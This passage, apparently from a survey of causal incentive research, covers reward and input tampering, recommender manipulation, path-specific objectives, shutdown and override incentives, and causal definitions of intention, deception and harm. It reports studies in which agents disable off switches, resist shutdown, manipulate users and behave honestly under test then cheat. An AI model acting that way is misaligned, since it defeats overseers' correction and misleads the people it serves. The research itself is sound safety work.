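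In the second design, the agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that function. Manipulating the user doesn't change the function, because no manipulation happens under the safe policy.

Each design can lead the agent to ignore a valid correction. The first requires the designer to specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative. The second design avoids this problem, but the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. An incentive to gather information can also be harmful in itself, for example if it leads the agent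 to interrogate the user forcefully. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should plan as though its current learning process will stay in place, so that it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process.

### Tampering with the inputs

In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, as if sticking small pictures on its camera lens. The unwanted path is now

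action → how the camera shows the world → observation → reward

The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the function is intact and only its input is false.

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent in the grid can remove the pictures later, so it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see then. Its beliefs stay accurate even when its observations are misleading, so a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly gives no reward for fake diamonds. The agent might now gain by altering the model that forms its beliefs, but it can again plan as though its current model will stay in use, as in the earlier remedy.

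This solution requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs, which may be only the internal state of a neural network. Observations must also reveal at some point whether the task is done, since otherwise the agent has no reason to represent this in its beliefs. None of these designs supplies a good reward function. They prevent an incentive to corrupt the function, but an agent can still exploit errors in it.

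*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a more recent design that trains each action on only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which takes the longer term into account. Its main theorem uses the path test from the previous section to show that ordinary reinforcement learning creates a control incentive on every later state and reward, while MONA limits the incentive to the state, reward and approval that immediately follow the action. The agent therefore has no incentive to use one step to set up tampering in a later one. It could still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, and it learns to plan ahead only as well as the overseer can judge plans.

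### Rewarding predicted clicks

The recommender from the previous section manipulates its users along the path post → mood → click, because angering them raises its click rate from 0.34 to 0.50. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) analyses the same incentive in media recommendation. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), in a simulation by Evans and a colleague, a recommender using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. It could then succeed more consistently by catering to the polarised users.

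In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that people like. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if developers fit the prediction model to past user data, as is common, the predictions depend on how users react to what they see.

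In past data, inflammatory posts have a click rate of 0.50, which includes clicks from users whom the posts made angry. A model that predicts clicks from the post and the user's original mood would reproduce this rate, and the recommender would still choose the inflammatory post. The model must instead predict how often users would click on a post if the post had not changed their mood.

### Path-specific objectives

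Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. The method trains the agent on a path-specific effect, the part of its action's effect that travels along chosen arrows only. If Z is the delicate variable, a is the action and a₀ is some default action, the agent maximises the expected value of

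U<sub>a, Z(a₀)</sub>

The new objective is the utility when the agent takes action a but Z has the value it would have had under a₀. The action can no longer raise the objective by changing Z.

If mood is the delicate variable and a calm post is the default, the calm post scores 0.34, its ordinary click rate. The inflammatory post scores 0.30, the rate calculated in the previous section for users whose moods stay as they would be after a calm post. The recommender now chooses the calm post, so the platform's actual click rate is 0.34 when it could have been 0.50.

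The result depends on the choice of default:

| Default | Users angry under the default | Score of calm post | Score of inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 20% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Either post with equal chance | 40% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Inflammatory post | 60% | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The inflammatory post scores higher whenever the default leaves more than a third of users angry. A platform that used its existing recommender as the default could therefore preserve the harm it wanted to remove. Farquhar and colleagues recommend simulating what would happen under a trustworthy policy. If this is impossible, designers can use a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or hold it at its current value. If the imagined value depended on the agent's action, even indirectly, the incentive would return. Designers also have to decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues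 call a complicated ethical decision.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1 and a short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can use it only by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person as staying in the way, takes the long route.

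Farquhar and colleagues then made the second agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident, and when it did, it took the short route. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, but fell to 0.9 once they subtracted a penalty of 11 for each push. The agent adapts to changes in the delicate variable, including those it causes by accident, but doesn't set out to cause them.

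The second experiment uses a simulated recommender from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). That paper warns that a learner that looks only one step ahead can miss an incentive that an outer training process reveals by selecting among many learners. In the simulation, each recommender learns to predict what users will click on, and every ten steps the training process replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This selection favours recommenders that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score so that it was calculated with users' preferences held at a baseline.

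They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. All three ways of choosing the baseline slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because users saw the same topics more often.

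### What nobody can observe

The score of 0.30 describes a situation that never occurs, because nobody sees one post while in the mood that another would have produced. When there is only one decision, we can still calculate the score from measured moods and click rates if we assume, as before, that the background influences are independent.

Unwanted incentives are harder to remove when interactions are longer. Suppose a post changes how much time a user spends on the platform, and this time affects both opinions and clicks. If opinions are delicate, the objective should count the direct effect of time on clicks but not its effect through opinions. Calculating this requires giving time two different values in the same case. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that even experiments cannot identify such effects without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by working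 in simulations, where the designer knows every function. For real users, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour, again under added assumptions.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing an incentive to influence a variable doesn't always prevent the influence. Suppose moderate users click on inflammatory posts at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2. With moods held at their calm-post values, the inflammatory post scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46, against 0.34 for the calm post. The recommender shows the inflammatory post because it gets more clicks even without changing anyone's mood, and 60% of users become angry as a side effect.

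Path-specific objectives therefore make an agent safe only if side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove. They credit Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* with a related warning that an agent may systematically influence a variable statistically related to its utility, even without an incentive to control it.

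Carey defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, that covers side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable, on average, more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. A graph allows an impact incentive if directed paths lead from the decision to the variable and from the decision to a utility. The two paths can be separate, so the recommender can have an impact incentive on users' votes even though it changes them only as a side effect.

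To limit such effects, designers can subtract a penalty, called an impact measure, for departures from the baseline. In the modified example, the inflammatory post has a real click rate of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 and raises the share of angry users by 0.4. If the penalty is λ times this increase, the calm post wins when 0.58 − 0.4λ < 0.34, which means λ > 0.6. An experiment can measure the share of angry users under each post, so designers don't need to know how the same user would have reacted to both.

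Penalizing departures from a baseline mood makes mood part of the recommender's utility, which gives the recommender a new incentive to keep users close to that baseline, whatever caused the change. Carey thinks this is appropriate if the platform wants to protect users from extremist content that others produce. If users should be free to develop new interests, a path-specific objective is more suitable.

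How we model the agent can also determine whether an effect counts as instrumental or as a side effect. A Q-learning system estimates the future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its influence on that state is a side effect. The system behaves identically in both cases, so a missing path in the second model's causal diagram is not evidence that the system is safe.

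### Overriding an agent's actions

People may also want to override an agent's actions or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent receives no reward after shutdown, an optimal policy resists shutdown whenever continuing has a higher expected reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expects to gain from reward tampering also gains by stopping people from switching it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the human override as a decision in the diagram, and the agent has a control incentive on that decision.

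These arguments concern agents that maximise reward in the environment as it is, overrides included. Some learning algorithms do something else. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action may differ from the one that is carried out. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, which requires an assumption about the next action:

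- Q-learning assumes the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not an overseer would allow it.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes the action that the agent's policy would choose.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, including any override.

A fourth method, evolution strategies, makes no such estimates. It tries out policies and favours those with more total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever overrode the agent. The proof applies to agents that store a separate value for each action in each state, and it requires training to cover every such combination infinitely often. The agent must also learn from the action carried out rather than the one it chose. Such an agent has no incentive to prevent overrides, because they don't affect the values it learns. Empirical Sarsa, if it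 converges, accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action, while evolution strategies account for both.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in three small environments. In the first, an overseer may stop the agent, which can prevent this by disabling an off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. In the third, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, it can act honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation and stops the agent if it cheats there.

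| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Task chosen | In simulation | In the real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes | real | cheats | tries to cheat |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes | real | cheats | tries to cheat |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no | simulated | cheats | tries to cheat |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no | real | behaves honestly | cheats |

The results for the third environment were the same in all 100 training runs. Agents trained with evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well while being tested and cheating afterwards. The supervisor kept catching the agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, so those agents earned little. Langlois and Everitt still consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

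The whisky results show that an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Designers can sometimes get the agent to avoid such damage while still ignoring overrides. When the agent is drunk, they let it learn from the action it chose instead of the random one carried out. The whisky's effect then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning avoids the whisky. Designers must decide in advance which interference the agent should ignore, and the method works only if the interference depends on the chosen action and not on an inspection of the whole policy, like the supervisor's test.

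### Conditions for accepting shutdown

An agent that doesn't resist an instruction may still influence whether anyone gives it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. It could manipulate users into staying, or open a new window after they ask it to stop. The general diagram contains the path

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

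Shutdown here includes shutting down any other agents that the system has created. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The agent must shut down if somebody sets the request from outside, including in situations where nobody would normally make one.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, shutting down has a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue.
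- **Caution:** the human's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it would be better than continuing, and an obedient agent complies, so the policy is at least as good as always shutting down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that switching it off would be a disaster.

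The definition doesn't rule out all manipulation. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might still let it continue because the overall result is good.

An agent could also benefit people by inferring for itself when they would be better off if it shut down. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. It allows a chatbot to manipulate its user and then do the opposite of what the user asks, as long as it correctly infers what the user wants. This policy becomes harmful if the user's values change and they simply want to be obeyed. A policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance remains at least as good as shutting down however people's values and requests change, provided they stay vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that no other policy has this property, so even an occasional failure to obey or to ensure vigilance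 removes the guarantee.

They compare several training methods against these conditions. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives, so that it has no reason to encourage or prevent the request. But the agent plans as if no request will come, and may create other agents that nobody can shut down. Causal indifference instead maximises the sum of two expected rewards:

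E[task reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

This is a path-specific objective with the request as the protected variable. The agent prepares for both possibilities but gains nothing by influencing which one occurs. However, it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so the guarantee holds only if its indifference is enough to keep the human vigilant.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the human's values as a hidden variable that the agent tries to learn and serve. The agent follows optimal instructions, but it may ignore a less rational person, or not accept a correction because its initial beliefs about human values were wrong.

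Carey and Everitt's own method maximises the task reward subject to all three conditions, and succeeds if any policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and a designer who knew this utility could train the agent to maximise it directly, with much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring reversible actions as a form of caution, or helping the human stay vigilant by having AI advisers debate a plan. Obedience doesn't require knowledge of human values, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network, because stopping abruptly could cause harm.

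## How can agency, intention, deception and harm be defined causally?

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram in which the decision and utility variables are already labelled. Labelling them is easy for a program that makes a single prediction but harder for a system with several trained parts, and a wrong label can hide an incentive. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues describe experiments that could determine the correct labels. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

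### Finding the agents in a system

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 75% and on the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. The diagram is

choice → position → cheese

where the last variable records whether the mouse gets the cheese.

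Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the last variable is the chance that the cheese is on the right. An ordinary intervention changes a variable on one occasion, after the mouse has settled on a policy, whereas an intervention on a mechanism applies on every occasion, so the mouse can learn about it and adapt.

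| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Gets cheese by choosing right | Gets cheese by choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that learns will choose right in the first row and left in the others. Its policy therefore depends on both other mechanisms, and the diagram has an arrow from each to the policy.

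The experimenter then cuts causal links to find out what the mouse is trying to achieve. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops reacting to how slippery the ice is, so position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, yet the mouse reacts to changes in where the cheese is, so the algorithm labels getting the cheese a utility. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops reacting altogether. It was therefore adapting because of its choice's effects, so the algorithm labels the choice a decision.

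Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change of mechanism and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to set each variable to any function of its parents. Every agent must be able to affect its own utility, and no two agents may share the same utility. If a robot and the person it assists do, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

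A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose it switches on a heater when the room is cold, and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a thermostat that switches on when the room is warm. The thermostat together with its design process therefore counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

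The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer, its blueprint and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correct readings. They consider each of these descriptions reasonable in its context, and call a choice of variables a frame for modelling the system.

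### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this method doesn't define which variables are mechanisms. One can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent only if those nodes are included. They also want a measure that comes in degrees, and they start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

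Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a utility U with some level of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. For a single decision D with n options and observation s,

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log π<sub>β</sub>(D | s) − log(1/n)]

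where π<sub>β</sub> chooses each option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]). The expectation is over what the system really does. The number β represents competence: at zero the predicted choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best option. With several decisions, the terms are added up.

Suppose that a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time, and that U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has β = log 2, which makes the two options proportional to 2 and 1/2 and so gives a probability of 80% to going towards the cheese. The score is

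0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. Doubling every utility makes no difference, because halving β gives the same prediction. A system always scores zero for a utility it cannot influence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but note that one could give such cases a negative score.

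If nobody knows the system's goal, researchers can take the highest score over many possible utilities. MacDermott and colleagues tested the score with known and unknown utilities on an agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal beside a cliff. When the utility was the reward the agent was given, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for a goal of one square and 16.8 for a goal of three squares. The larger goal scored lower because more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When the utility was unknown, the score stayed between 32 and 35 for every goal size, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal. The scores for unknown utilities are estimates of a lower bound, because the search may miss the utility that best predicts the agent's behavior.

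The score also depends on which variables are chosen. Any system that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A system may also score low because nobody measured the variable it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

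Another weakness of MEG is that it measures only how a system behaves under current conditions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If we treat the rock's size as its decision and a blocked pipe as its utility, the rock gets the maximum score. The test for adaptation correctly rules out the rock as an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might distinguish true goals from accidental ones, but leave this to future work.

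We also can't tell from a score of 0.19 whether the mouse is clumsy or only mildly interested in cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring how far models use their capabilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model can look up prices and pick the lowest of three numbers. If we ask it for the cheapest of three flights and it books the first one it looks up, it fails because it lacks goal-directedness, not ability. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that reasoning in writing before answering makes models more goal-directed in some cases and less so in others.

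### Intended effects and side effects

A goal-directed system has many effects it isn't aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* separates intended effects from unintended ones with a counterfactual test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurer pays 100, the garage was worth 60 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. Then starting the fire gains him 40.

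| Guaranteed even if Bob doesn't start the fire | His gain from not starting it | Is the outcome intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | no |
| The insurer pays | 100 | yes |

Bob knew that the car would burn, but this wasn't a reason for starting the fire. The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ and requires

E<sub>π</sub>[U] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[U<sub>Y_π</sub>]

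where Y is a set of outcomes that keep the values they would have had under π. Y can contain several outcomes because people often have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough. All three are intended because they pass the test together and no smaller set does. The condition about smaller sets excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

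Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also fixes outcomes only in the cases where the agent's action made the difference. Suppose a recommender wants people to watch videos, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The recommender intends the other users to watch, but not the sleeping users, who would have left the app on regardless. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite answers if a sleeping user is the best outcome for the recommender. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can't intend what it believes it can't influence. They also prove that a graph allows an intention to cause an outcome if and only if it allows an instrumental control incentive on that variable.

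Lawyers may find this definition too narrow. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it doesn't need the passengers to die, yet the law can treat their deaths as intended because they were almost certain to follow. Ward and colleagues call this indirect intent and deliberately leave it out.

The verdict can also change with the choice of variables. Suppose the modeller uses one variable, fire damage, for both the garage and the car. If the damage were guaranteed even without Bob's fire, he would lose the garage and receive the insurance, for the same gain of 40. The damage, including the damage to the car, then counts as intended. The modeller needs separate variables for the garage and the car to get the right answer.

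Applying the definition requires the agent's own view of the world. Ward and colleagues take an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Because the beliefs of AI systems are hard to inspect, they propose a behavioural test for these systems, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent has an optimal policy under every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

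They apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of one agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself the reason for its policy. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin was moved, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

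Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to the theorem's conditions because it adapts to the situation its prompt describes. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

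A third case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two readings. Like Louis, the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintended. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the new wording made it put more weight on avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intended. The test can't distinguish these readings, because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and gave the model new information.

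### Deception between agents

Deception needs at least two agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops causal games, which are causal influence diagrams where each agent has its own decisions and utilities. Because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, analysts usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. They must also specify whether an intervention happens before or after the agents choose their policies, since the agents can adapt their policies only if it happens before.

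*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a definition for such games in the form of a program. One agent deceives another about a claim if, in some possible case,

- it intends to cause the other agent's decision,
- the other agent believes the claim,
- it does not believe the claim itself, and
- the claim is false.

Suppose 80% of a dealer's used cars are sound. The dealer knows which ones, earns 1 for each sale, and tells every customer the car is sound. A customer gains 1 from buying a sound car and loses 2 from a faulty one. Buying is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, so customers buy, and neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. When the car is faulty, the dealer intends the sale, because honesty would be just as profitable if the customer were certain to buy anyway. The dealer also knows the claim is false, so this is deception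 if the customer believes it.

Whether the dealer deceives the buyer depends on what counts as believing his claim. She may know that he praises every car, and buy only because the odds are good. If believing a claim means acting as though it were true, she believes it and he deceives her, even though she has learned nothing from what he said. If belief requires more than 80% confidence, there is no deception. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is also difficult.

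The definition rightly excludes honest mistakes, such as that of a dealer who thinks the car is sound. It also covers a dealer who has no opinion about the car, since it requires only that he doesn't believe the claim. But the four conditions don't require the dealer to have caused the false belief. If the customer got it from an advertisement and the dealer closes the sale with a discount, he meets all four conditions without having misled her. People would disagree about whether his silence is deceptive.

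Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) use a broader definition in *AI Deception*, under which a system deceives if it regularly leads others to believe false things while pursuing some aim other than the truth. The system must produce the false belief, which excludes the dealer with the discount. The definition is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require knowing what the system believes, but it could also cover a system that misleads people because it is mistaken.

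The experiments in the 2023 paper compare two ways of preventing deception in small games. One is a path-specific objective, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the other agent's decision. The other, called shielding, checks policies against the definition of deception and blocks deceptive ones. In the first game, an agent without either safeguard learned to deceive, while both methods led to the best honest policy. In the second game, the agent could gain utility only by influencing the other agent. Shielding again led to the best honest policy, but the path-specific objective left the agent with nothing to learn because it removed the incentive for honest influence too.

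In an ordinary causal game, all the agents share the same correct beliefs about the game. The customer knows that the dealer profits from every sale, so she discounts his praise. Many real deceptions work because the victim is wrong about the game, for example when she thinks the dealer is a disinterested friend. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025), Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward extend multi-agent influence diagrams to agents with different beliefs about the game, including beliefs about what the others believe. A dealer who exploits the customer's trust needs a belief about what she believes.

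### Harm compared with what would have happened

People can come to harm without anyone intending it or deceiving them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy: an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. In a situation x with outcome y, the harm is

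h(a, x, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y* ranges over the outcomes the default could have produced in the same case, and U is the utility of the person affected. Because of the maximum, a case counts as harm only if the person would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Their medical example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the effect of each treatment doesn't depend on whether the patient would have survived without it, the results are:

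| | Patients who survive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With either treatment, 30 more patients in a hundred survive than with no treatment, so the benefit minus the harm is 0.3 in each row. But treatment 2 kills 10 patients in a hundred who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors favour treatment 1 for this reason, while an agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two.

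To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its utility. They tested this on a model of aripiprazole, a schizophrenia drug, fitted to clinical trial data. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing the drug's average effect by only 2%.

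Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant averse to variance never chooses this option and prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as though it had caused them. An assistant averse to harm never lowers her expected return.

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it can be calculated from situations, actions and outcomes alone, as rewards learned from human feedback usually can. They prove that for every factual objective there is some distributional shift after which an optimal policy is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as well for the person and cause less expected harm. This holds even if the agent retrains after the shift. The theorem assumes that the person's preferences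 among the default action and at least two others depend to some extent on the outcomes.

For example, suppose that human feedback penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, so the agent learns to prefer treatment 1. If the treatments then swap properties, so that treatment 1 kills a fifth of patients and treatment 2 kills none, both still have a survival rate of 80%. The agent sees the same data and keeps choosing treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

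Richens and colleagues' own objective avoids this only if the agent knows the new causal model, and a trial that records survival would not reveal the swap. Even the original figure of 0.1 depends on an assumption about how many of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have died anyway. The harm could be anywhere from zero, if all of them would have died, to 0.2, if all would have lived, and a trial would give the same results in either case.

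The definition also requires a default action. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she hasn't harmed him, because the default is to give nothing. If she is a shop assistant and he has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing defaults. They argue that questions about harm always involve a comparison, just as a drug is effective only compared with something else.

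Measuring harm sometimes also requires choosing which causal paths to count. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the total harm is zero. To conclude that Alice harmed him, we have to ignore the path by which her theft prevented Eve's. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can spare him only by shooting him. If we again ignore the path by which Alice's act prevents Eve's, Alice harms Bob, although she shot him to prevent something worse. Richens and colleagues point out that a theft and a shooting can have identical causal models but call for different answers, and they conclude that there is more than one kind of harm.

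In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) and *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead propose a single definition that doesn't require choosing a causal path. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of utility, when another action would have led to a better one. To test for causation, they allow other variables to be held at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

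Richens and colleagues reply with the case of a soldier drowning in a river while an officer watches from the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong, and their own definition gives a harm of zero.

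Under both definitions, whether an action counts as harm depends on which variables the model contains. If the model leaves out the sharpshooters and includes only the fact that the soldier dies either way, the rival definition also implies that the officer did not harm him. If it leaves out Eve and includes only the fact that Bob loses his clubs either way, neither definition implies that Alice harmed him.

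## Must a capable agent learn how its world works causally?

The definitions of intention, deception and harm all require a causal model of the agent's environment, and some researchers doubt that anyone can build one for a realistic system. It may be possible to get the model from the agent itself. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Their proof also gives a way to recover that model from the agent's decisions.

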